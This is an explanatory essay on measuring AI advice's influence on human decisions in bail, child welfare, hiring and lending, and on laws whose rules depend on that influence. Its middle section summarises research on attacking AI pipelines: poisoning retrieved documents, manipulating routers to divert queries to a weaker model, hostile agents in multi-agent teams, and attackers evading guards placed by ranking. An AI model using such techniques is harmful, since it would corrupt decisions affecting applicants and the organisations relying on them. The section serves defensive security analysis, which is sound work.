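*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person and an AI as forming their opinions from a common pool of cues. The more cues they share (their informational overlap), the less the AI can add to what the person already knows. When overlap is high, the person can therefore often agree with the AI even though it has little influence on them.

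### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer's measure uses more of the record than an agreement rate does. It is the uncertainty left in the outcome once the system's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty in the outcome:

human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Here Z is the outcome and Y is the system's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

An outcome that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is certain has an entropy of 0.

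Suppose the system says yes half the time and the person follows it 90% of the time, whether it says yes or no. The final answer is then yes in half of all cases, so H(Z) = 1 bit. Once we know the system's output, the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.469 bits.

The human share is 0.469/1, or 47%. This may seem high for someone who overrules only one recommendation in ten, but an outsider who knows only the recommendation cannot tell which ones she will overrule. The share falls quickly as agreement approaches 100%:

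| Agreement with the system | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

Douer and Meyer found the degree of responsibility unsuitable for designing systems because it describes one past outcome, while a designer needs to know what a person will contribute on average over many future cases. They calculated this for an ideal user who knows how good the system is and makes the best use of its advice. If the system is more than twice as good as the user at telling two kinds of case apart, the user's share falls below 20%.

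Real users may keep a larger share of the decision than they should. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students acted as factory inspectors and sorted rectangles into "intact" (usually shorter) and "defective" (usually longer). A red or green signal showed how a classification system had classified each rectangle, and each student worked with both a weaker and a stronger system. For half of the students, the two kinds of rectangle overlapped little enough that they could judge them about as well as the stronger system. For the other half, the kinds overlapped more, and the students could judge them only about as well as the weaker system.

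| Student's own ability | System | Human share predicted for an ideal user | Human share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap is in the second row. These students overrated their own ability and would have done better by just following the signal, so a large human share doesn't prove that oversight is good. The task was artificial, with one visible feature and feedback after every answer, so the percentages may not apply to loan officers.

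The measure has the same weakness as an agreement rate if an analyst calculates it from ordinary records. It is one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of association, so both loan officers above get 47%. If a person and a system both made perfect decisions, the person's share would be zero even if she never saw the system's output. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would get 100%.

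The person's share can also change even if she overrules the system at the same rate. The lender's system refuses 170 of 1,000 applications. An officer who overruled 10% of its recommendations would approve 17 of those 170 applicants and refuse 83 of the other 830, for a total of 236 refusals. H(Z) would then be 0.788 bits, and her share would be 59%, compared with 47% if the system refused half of the applications. To find out how much the advice influences her, the lender has to vary the advice or whether she sees it.

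### Showing the advice at random

The simplest experiment is to show the decision-maker the advice in randomly chosen cases and hide it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a set of scores that use age and criminal history to estimate the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into advice either to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail.

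A clerk numbered the cases in sequence, and court staff gave the judge the scores and advice only for even-numbered cases. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge required cash bail about equally often with and without the scores, so the researchers concluded that the scores had little overall effect on decisions.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published counts that show more. The percentages below follow from those counts:

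| | Advice hidden (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the advice was release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail when the advice was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Human share by the information measure | 91% | 83% |

The judge would have matched the advice in about 70% of cases without seeing it. Showing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. An auditor who had only the second column might wrongly conclude that the scores decided three-quarters of the cases. The advice made decisions more lenient for some people and harsher for others, so the overall bail rate hardly moved.

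The last row shows how association distorts the information measure. When the judge could not see the advice, the true human share was 100%, but the formula gives 91%. Showing the advice accounts for only the further fall from 91% to 83%.

The 5.6 points are a net figure, so the advice may have changed more decisions than that if it also pushed the judge away from some recommendations. A judge who often sees the scores might learn which factors affect them and apply that knowledge when the scores are hidden. The trial would then understate the scores' influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

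A larger trial in Utah gave a similar result in a very different setting. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The researchers randomised by defendant. Utah judges were much harsher than the advice. They required cash bail despite advice to release in 52.7% of all cases without the scores and 46.1% of all cases with them.

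When the opposite kind of disagreement (5.0% and 5.6% of cases) is also counted, agreement in Utah rose from 42.3% to 48.3% once the advice was shown. This 6.0-point increase was close to the 5.6-point increase in Dane County, although agreement in Utah was more than 27 points lower. Two regulators who relied on agreement alone would have reached opposite conclusions about tools with similar average effects.

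The lender could run the same experiment by hiding the recommendation from its officer on a random half of applications. It would need more than 1,000 applications. With 1,000, at the Dane County rates of agreement, the standard error would be about 2.8 points, so an effect of 5.6 points would be barely distinguishable from chance.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Many organisations will not hide advice at random, but some attach different advice to scores above and below a fixed cut-off. People just below the cut-off are nearly identical to those just above it, so a sudden change in decisions at that point is probably due to the advice.

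*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) used this method to study sentencing in Virginia, where courts introduced risk scores for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. Defendants who scored below a cut-off received a recommendation for diversion, an alternative to jail or prison. Those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

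The advice influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion. Judges often had aims that the score did not reflect. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they received higher scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the advice, the increase was 15 percentage points.

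This design measures the influence of advice only in cases near the cut-off, and a judge may respond differently to someone with a very high or very low score. Influence can also change over time. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges seemed to use the scores less as the years passed, so a trial in a tool's first year may not show how much influence the tool has in its fifth.

### Learning from accidental errors

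A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave child-welfare workers wrong risk scores. Researchers could learn a lot from such errors, but introducing them deliberately would be unethical when a child's safety is at stake. The county's tool gives each call to its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20, and a worker decides whether to "screen in" the call for investigation. If the predicted risk that the county will remove a child from home is high enough, the tool marks the call as a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

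The fault caused some of the tool's inputs to be miscalculated, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool.

Introducing the tool seems to have changed which calls the county investigated. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, but the rate for calls that met the mandatory threshold rose from 58% to 71%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have caused the rise, although the researchers found no change in policy or in the type of calls at that time.

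Workers relied on more than the displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. When a call should have been mandatory to screen in, they were about equally likely to do so whether the displayed score was high or low. If they had followed the displayed score, they would have missed many of the calls where it was low.

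Workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all calls marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They might have screened in many of the mistakenly marked calls anyway, so the 57% does not measure the label's influence. Measuring that would require similar calls without the label.

The two main findings are hard to reconcile. If the tool raised screen-ins of high-risk calls by 13 points, we would expect a wrongly low score to lower them again. Workers may have learned from the tool which facts in a file to look for, and so found them even when the score was wrong. Or too few high-risk calls may have had very low displayed scores for a difference to show.

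### Passing some low-ranked candidates to the reviewer

The methods above measure how much advice influences the cases that a person reviews. When an AI filter also decides which cases reach that person, the organisation can measure the filter's influence by sending the person a random sample of the rejected cases.

In the hiring funnel, an AI ranking passes 50 of 1,000 applications to a recruiter. Suppose the employer adds 50 applications chosen at random from the other 950 and shuffles them in. The recruiter must not know which are which, or the ranking will influence her judgment of them too. If she considers 20 of the top 50 suitable for interview and 2 of the random 50, the employer can estimate how many suitable people the ranking excluded:

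950 × 2/50 = 38.

In that case the ranking would have left out nearly twice as many suitable people as it sent to the recruiter. But a sample of 50 is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 people to 130. The employer could narrow it by having the recruiter read a few randomly chosen applications from those left out of each vacancy's shortlist, then combining the results. This would take the recruiter some time, but it would also give a few of those applicants a chance.

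### Experiments with biased advice

Researchers can measure an AI's influence on people's choices by making its recommendations favour one group among equally good candidates and seeing whether the choices change to match.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, did this with 528 people in the United States, who completed 1,526 screening tasks. Each task offered two equally qualified white candidates, two equally qualified candidates from another racial group, and one unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. The recommendations imitated those of a language model. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

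| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates: AI | Share favouring white candidates: participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Severely biased advice moved participants' choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction, several times the effect of the bail scores. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates when it was severely biased towards other candidates than when they had no advice.

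These results are strong evidence that human reviewers can follow biased advice, but they probably overstate its effect on ordinary hiring. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. A real recruiter will find some candidates much better than others, and advice is likely to matter most when the choice is close. The participants were also members of an online research panel, and the jobs were fictional. However, previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, which weakens the objection that professionals would have resisted the advice.

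In an earlier experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either without AI, with a "fair" AI that disregarded gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that took both into account and strongly favoured men. The applicants were real people who had completed an arithmetic task or a lending game, and participants' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had performed.

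The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Participants were still as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. Human reviewers can therefore pass on a machine's bias or reintroduce bias that its designers removed. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that summarised the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

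### What makes the influence larger or smaller

Independent information seems to protect reviewers from bad advice. Allegheny's workers had the details of the call and the county's records, and they had made these decisions without a score before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped but could not test either explanation. They also ask whether workers hired after a tool is introduced will be as good at spotting its mistakes. If not, the AI's influence could grow as experienced staff leave, even if the software and rules stay the same.

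Reviewers who disagree with the goal a tool is designed to achieve will also rely on it less. Douer and Meyer's model predicts this even for a very accurate tool, and Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants fits that prediction. An organisation that wants its reviewers to follow good advice therefore needs to find out whether they agree with the tool's goal.

Heavy workloads probably increase the AI's influence. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier studies which found that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too much on decision aids. Wilson and colleagues gave every participant the same four-minute limit, chosen to match the pace of real screening, so their experiment does not show how much difference more time would have made.

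A reviewer's decision may also depend on whether they see the file or the advice first. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examines real recruiters who could either look at an AI's recommended candidates before searching for others themselves or skip the recommendations. They chose separately for each job, often based on its industry and how difficult it seemed, so any difference between the two groups of searches could come from the jobs rather than the recommendations. Assigning the order at random would remove this problem.

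The lender could have the officer record a provisional decision before she sees the recommendation. The log would then show every time she changed her mind. But writing down a decision may make her more reluctant to change it, so the recommendation might have influenced her more under the old routine than the log shows for the new one.

The effect of giving reasons is less clear. Allegheny's tool displayed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the inputs might have helped workers notice the fault, or might have persuaded them that they didn't need to check the original records. The European professionals saw reasons and still followed discriminatory advice, but no group in the experiment received the same advice without reasons.

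This gap matters more now that language models write the recommendations. The field studies in Wisconsin, Utah, Virginia and Pennsylvania all tested numerical scores, and Wilson and colleagues simulated a language model's choices without giving participants its arguments. A persuasive paragraph could influence reviewers more than a number does, or it could contain mistakes that a careful reader would catch. An organisation could test this by randomly giving its reviewers no advice, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with written reasons, using enough cases to report the effects of good and bad advice separately.

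## Does influence in ordinary use show where a pipeline can be attacked?

A lender that has measured how much each component influences its refusals may want to use the same figures to decide which components to protect. Safeguards slow a pipeline down and sometimes block harmless messages, so checking every output may be impractical.

One view is that the lender should protect the components that matter most on ordinary cases. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to teams of AI agents, ranking the channels between them using attack-free runs and a map of the workflow. This is practical because most organisations have plenty of ordinary cases but few records of attacks.

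The opposing view is that an attacker will make a normally idle component affect the outcome. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or money that the action can reach. It warns that past cases are a poor guide to the probability because an adversary works to invalidate estimates based on them. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on teams of agents, says that a single compromised agent can lead the whole team to a wrong decision.

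### Average influence and reach

The two views rely on different quantities. Average influence is how much a component changes outcomes over ordinary cases, and credit is one measure of it. Reach is the largest change that control of the component allows. For component cᵢ and outcome event *A*, it can be written as

reach = Σ [ max Y_A(x; do(cᵢ = o)) − Y_A(x) ],

where the sum runs over all cases *x* and the maximum is over every output *o* that the rest of the pipeline will accept.

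For the fictitious lender, reach depends heavily on what the attacker wants:

| What the attacker controls | Refusals that could become approvals | Approvals that could become refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 20 | 830 |
| Judge | 70 | 830 |
| Fraud score | 110 | 830 |

One objection is enough to refuse an applicant, so an attacker who controls either the rule or the judge can have everyone refused. Getting an applicant approved is harder, because the other component can still object. The judge has nearly twice the rule's credit (110 against 60), but controlling it gives an attacker no more power to cause refusals than controlling the rule does.

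If the lender refused applicants only when both components objected, the asymmetry would reverse. An attacker who controlled either component could get all 80 refused applicants approved, but could add only 20 refusals by controlling the judge or 70 by controlling the rule. A lender that worries mainly about fraudsters should therefore prefer to refuse when either component objects, while one that worries about sabotage has reason to require both to object.

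The fraud score's 110 is its total effect on refusals, and assumes that the attacker forges the score so that it has the same effect as hiding it. It exceeds the judge's 70 and the rule's 20 combined because both components reject the same 80 applicants. An attacker who controls only one component cannot prevent those refusals, but a forged score stops the rule from rejecting these applicants and the judge from rejecting most of them. An attacker can therefore change more outcomes through a shared input than through any single component that uses it.

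The true figure could be higher. In the Bitcoin audit by Chaughule and colleagues, the deployed judge flagged nothing when given a low score but still flagged some cases when the score was hidden, so a forged low score may suppress more flags than a missing one.

Nuclear engineers also distinguish a component's usual contribution to risk from the effect of its failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* names two common measures. Fussell-Vesely importance is roughly the share of total risk that involves the component's failure, and risk achievement worth is how many times higher the risk would be if the component were certain to fail. A reliable backup pump can score low on the first and high on the second. If we treat the lender's refusals as the risk, the corresponding shares are 12% for the rule (20/170) and 41% for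 the judge (70/170), but either could multiply refusals by 5.9 (1,000/170). The comparison is limited because pump failures, unlike attacks, are not deliberately timed.

### Tampering with retrieved documents

An attacker who can add documents to the collection that a retriever searches may change a system's answers without touching its models. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, tested six existing attacks of this kind on 500 questions, with and without a reranker, the model that reorders retrieved documents before the generator reads them. The table shows the attack that was most successful without one:

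| | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no attack | 33.4% | 37.4% |
| Correct answers, under attack | 4.2% | 36.6% |
| Attacker's chosen answer, under attack | 85.8% | 3.0% |

The reranker adds only 4 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary questions but 32.4 points under attack, although its training included no attacks. An analyst who judges components by their influence in ordinary use can therefore badly underrate one that works as a defence. The reranker was less effective against another attack, whose success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%.

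This protection largely disappears if the attacker plans for it. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested attacks on six language models and three sets of questions. Three earlier attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time against a retriever alone, but only 12% to 37% once the system also split documents into short passages and reranked them. An attack designed for those stages succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. Four additional defences lowered that only to between 65% and 86%.

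These percentages are for questions the attacker chose in advance. An attack on a handful of questions would barely change average accuracy over thousands, so an organisation that monitored only the average could miss it.

### Diverting queries to another model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, tested four routers that choose between GPT-4o and a weaker model, Mixtral 8x7B. On 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-4o alone scored 58 and Mixtral 14. Each router normally sent half of the problems to each model. The researchers then simulated an attacker who could see the router's scores and wanted to lower the quality of the answers:

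| Type of router | Share of GPT-4o's problems diverted to Mixtral | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 94.8% | 38.0 | 15.1 |
| BERT classifier | 74.2% | 34.0 | 18.1 |
| Similarity to past queries | 71.4% | 38.0 | 21.5 |
| Language model | 10.4% | 33.0 | 33.8 |

The last router looks safe against this attacker, but a different attack diverted 29.8% of its problems and lowered the score to 25.7. When trying to raise costs instead, the attacker got the same router to send GPT-4o 85.8% of the problems that Mixtral would normally have handled. As with the lender, how far an attacker can shift decisions in one direction is a poor guide to how far they can shift them in the other.

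No later stage in these systems checked the answers, so only the weaker model's ability limited the damage. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the two models scored 73 and 60, so diverting one of these queries to the weaker model would do much less damage. A router therefore needs the most protection where the models behind it differ most in ability.

The researchers also built a filter that screens queries before they reach the router. It detected more than 99% of existing attacks and, on average, wrongly blocked fewer than 2.5% of ordinary queries. However, experience with rerankers suggests that the filter may fail against an attack designed to evade it.

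### One faulty agent in a team

The damage one hostile agent can do depends on its position in the team. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested this by placing a hostile agent in teams of six. Averaged over six families of language models, the attack succeeded 65% of the time when the hostile agent was at the hub and 24% when it was at the edge. When all the agents could communicate with each other, it succeeded 33% of the time, presumably because each honest agent also heard from four other honest agents.

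An older study seems to conflict with this finding. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) cites the study, in which faulty agents lowered performance by 5.5% in a hierarchy, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other layouts. The two findings are compatible if a supervisor can correct a faulty subordinate but nobody can correct a faulty supervisor. In the older study, agents that challenged or reviewed the others' work recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

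Li and colleagues replaced the messages on one channel at a time with false ones and counted how many correct decisions became wrong. In their main test, five agents decide whether a customer should get a refund, exchange or repair. On average, about 35% of correct decisions became wrong when the agents worked in a chain and 10% when they were all connected. When identical agents debated a question that all of them had seen, no layout averaged more than about 7%. The later agents limited the damage in these debates because they had the facts they needed to reject a false message.

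The channels also differed in what Li and colleagues call exposure (how easily an outsider could use a channel) and criticality (the harm a false message would cause). The most critical channels ran between internal agents. Corrupting them succeeded about 70% of the time in one layout, but an attacker would need access to the system's internals. Attacks on the more accessible channels succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. False messages from the database agent were more dangerous than those from the customer-facing agent, because the other agents treated database reports as facts.

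The lender should also consider how exposed each component is to applicants. Applicants supply much of the information that the fraud model and the judge read, while the rule reads only the score. An applicant can therefore try to influence the judge directly, but can influence the rule only through the fraud model.

### Guarding only the most influential components

Giloni and colleagues tested whether ranking agents by influence could make safeguards faster. In each of nine workflows, they used CAIR, which ranks agents by rewriting their outputs, to choose half of the agents and applied toxicity filters only to those. Compared with filtering every agent, this reduced delay by 27.72%, but the rate of non-toxic outputs fell by 4.76%. The rate fell further, by 13.20%, in workflows where an orchestrator calls agents as needed.

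For accidental toxic output, this seems a reasonable trade-off, except perhaps in orchestrator workflows. But Giloni and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the ranking and could target the unguarded half. CAIR's extreme rewrites help here because they bring its scores closer to reach than to average influence. But the rewrites must be valid responses, and an attacker isn't bound by that limit.

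Li and colleagues tested informed attackers. They ranked channels by the average of eight features. Six come from the map of the workflow, and the other two measure how much accuracy on ordinary tasks falls when the researchers remove a channel or blank out its messages. The top 10% of channels in this ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 16.9% for a ranking based on the map alone and 15.5% for a random choice. A ranking made with full knowledge of the attacks would have reached 39.6%. This is strong evidence that experiments on ordinary cases can show where an attack would do the most harm, at least when the attacker does not respond to the defence.

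The researchers then let the defender guard two channels and the attacker corrupt three. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three simple layouts and two models:

| Channels the defender guards | Attacker knows the ranking | Attacker also knows how the defender chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two at random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two at random from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |

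Guarding the top-ranked channels helps against an attacker who knows only the ranking, because that attacker targets the same channels. If the attacker knows which channels are guarded, they can target the others, and the ranking then protects the system no better than choosing channels to guard at random. Choosing at random from the top four helps, but the attack still succeeds almost half the time. CAIR's saving would probably shrink in the same way if an attacker learned which agents had filters. An organisation that relies on such a ranking should keep it secret, vary which components it guards, and always guard any component with a very large reach.

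### Faults and updates

A pipeline can also move outside its usual conditions without an attacker. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) analyses 150 incidents in working systems and concludes that systems built from several AI components fail in ways that the individual components do not.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. About 80% of the faults that took effect ended in failure. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% had no immediate warning, rising to 76.2% when messages arrived with part of their content missing. In those cases, the next agent carried on with incomplete evidence. Similarly, a lender's judge might approve an application because the page showing the missed payments never arrived.

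Layout mattered much more than the choice of model. Systems with a flat layout completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for a sequence of agents and 3.2% for a hierarchy. In matched comparisons, switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5%. The flat layout helped mainly when a later agent could get the missing evidence by another route. If the same fault affected every route, the evidence could not be recovered. The lender has this weakness because its two checks, the rule and the judge, rely on the same fraud score.

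Conditions can also change which components have influence. While a fault was cutting off the judge's prompt in the Bitcoin pipeline, the gate cancelled a flag in only 2 of 160 cases, so an engineer might have removed it as useless. When the judge received the full prompt, the gate cancelled most of the judge's flags. Rewording a prompt can have an equally large effect, as it did for some judges tested on the Bitcoin cases.

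Model updates are harder to notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can change a hosted model while customers keep calling it at the same address, and that providers rarely disclose what got worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge search results and found a regression rate of only 2.3% when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash. The rates were much higher for nearly all model families when the prompt required several steps of reasoning.

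Even an update that changed only 2.3% of the judge's verdicts could matter to the lender, because that is 23 out of 1,000, more than the 20 refusals that depend on the rule alone. The lender could not easily predict which verdicts would change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several warning signs, such as the new model's confidence, and none worked for every task and update. The lender should therefore rerun a fixed set of past applications after each update and recalculate both influence and reach. Li and colleagues likewise recommend refreshing their ranking whenever a component changes.

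### A test that could settle the question

Li and colleagues have come closest to a decisive experiment, but they inserted false messages directly into channels between agents, and their main test had only 20 customer-service tasks. A fuller test would use a pipeline like the lender's, with a retriever, a shared score, fixed rules and a judge. Using only ordinary cases, one team would rank the components by credit, by the effect of switching each one off, and by reach. It would then lock the rankings and give each ranking the same budget for safeguards, with a random choice of components for comparison.

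A second team would attack the pipeline with only the access that a real applicant, supplier or employee might have. Some attackers would know nothing about the safeguards, some would know the ranking, and some would know which components were protected. The researchers would count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, because a component's reach can differ a lot between the two. The team would also have to attack the whole pipeline, because testing components in isolation does not show how robust the complete system is (*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, 2026).

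If safeguards placed according to influence in ordinary use still outperformed randomly placed ones against the best-informed attackers, organisations could safely use one ranking for both purposes. If only safeguards placed according to reach did so, organisations would need a separate security analysis. Repeating the test after a model update would show how long either ranking stays useful.

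## How much influence is enough for the law to apply?

Several laws give people rights over a decision only if technology influenced it enough. A lender therefore has to estimate its system's influence to find out what it owes the people it refuses. Four of these laws set the threshold in different places:

| Law | When it applies | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | A system's output "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes it | 1 January 2027 |
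| California, privacy regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect | May 2018 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 6 | A system has a listed high-risk use, unless it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence decisions | Originally August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 |

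### California and the European Union

California's test depends on what the human reviewer does. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore cover an employer whose recruiter accepts every recommendation without reading the files, but not one whose recruiter meets these conditions and is still swayed by the recommendations.

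The GDPR's test covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, which seems narrower still because a single human signature might take a decision outside it. The EU's Court of Justice limited this exception in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant might get no explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

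The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. In Colorado, businesses now object to this kind of evidence of how often scores and decisions agree.

The EU's AI Act starts from a list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness. A listed system can escape the high-risk rules if it does not materially influence decisions, but only if its task is one of four kinds:

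- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions
- preparing for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which excludes most systems that score or rank applicants. A component could therefore count as high-risk because of the task it performs, even if it has no measurable effect on outcomes.

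### Colorado's two-part definition

Colorado's law, signed by the governor in May 2026, replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes the older test as requiring only that a system assist a decision and be capable of altering it. That was close to a test of reach, while the new test depends on what the system's output did. An AI judge that never objected to anyone could therefore meet the old test but not the new one.

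The Colorado General Assembly defined "materially influence" in two parts, and both must be true:

- The output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, which means more than a negligible one.
- The output affects the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying or otherwise "meaningfully altering how" the business decides.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

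The second part is ambiguous, because a ranking can change how an employer decides without changing whom it hires. In the hiring funnel, the recruiter might have picked the same five people from all 1,000 applications. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules from August, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, suggest that the ranking would count anyway. In one example, an employer uses a system to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews and must give the other 77 the information that the law requires after an adverse outcome. On that reading, the employer in the funnel would owe the same information to all 950 applicants the ranking dropped, although at most five of them could have got a job.

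Some uses fall outside Colorado's law however much influence they have. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes activities related to fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls. The law would therefore not cover the Bitcoin pipeline, even though the pipeline's override produced nearly all the flags.

The lender could make the same argument about its fraud model and the rule that applies the score, but less convincingly, because it uses the score to refuse loans and lending is one of the law's seven covered areas. The judge would be even harder to exclude because it assesses the whole file. The AI Act raises a similar question because its entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

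### Tools that summarise and route

Colorado also excludes tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, apparently because such tools leave the decision to a person. But a summary can change outcomes as much as a score can.

Suppose a loan officer reads AI summaries instead of files, and 30 of the summaries leave out the applicant's explanation for a missed payment. If she refuses 20 applicants she would have approved after reading their full files, the summariser has changed as many decisions as switching off the lender's rule would change.

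Routing can also affect outcomes. If a router splits similar applications between an officer who approves 80% and one who approves 60%, at least one applicant in five would get a different decision from the other officer.

The exclusion covers only a tool that does nothing else, so one that ends its summary with a recommendation would not qualify. A router that sends applications straight to automatic refusal would not qualify either, because it does not present them for human review. The attorney general's proposals also treat any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference, so a tool that describes an applicant as evasive in its summary might lose the exclusion.

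The privacy research centre EPIC, the consumer federation CFA and the children's advocacy group Fairplay wanted the state to confirm that the law covers a business that uses ChatGPT to produce a score for a decision. Their *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026) argues that this use should count even though ChatGPT does not usually produce scores.

None of these limits would apply to a neutral summary that omits an important fact. The law excludes routine processes such as administrative routing only if they do not materially influence access to a covered service, but its exclusion for summarising tools has no such condition. A business could therefore rely on the summarising exclusion without checking whether its summaries change decisions.

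### The attorney general's two standards

The statute does not define "de minimis", but it allows the attorney general to clarify when an output materially influences a decision. In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two options:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an output is too minor to count | Its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental | It was not a substantial factor, which may be the case if independent information played a significantly larger role |
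| Evidence that the output was too minor | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before the output was available, never viewed it or decided against it; a documented cut-off decided the case; or other evidence shows independent judgment | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, the outcome was consistent with it, and she had the authority and knowledge to decide |

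Under Standard 1, a business cannot excuse an output by showing that something else mattered more, whereas under Standard 2 it sometimes can.

Both standards include the same presumption. It covers outputs that limit the options, set a threshold or produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar inference. The state presumes that such an output materially influenced the decision if three conditions hold:

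- The output concerns the person whom the decision affects.
- The decision-maker reviewed it, or someone used it to screen the data she received.
- It is "consistent with the outcome".

The business can then rebut the presumption with evidence.

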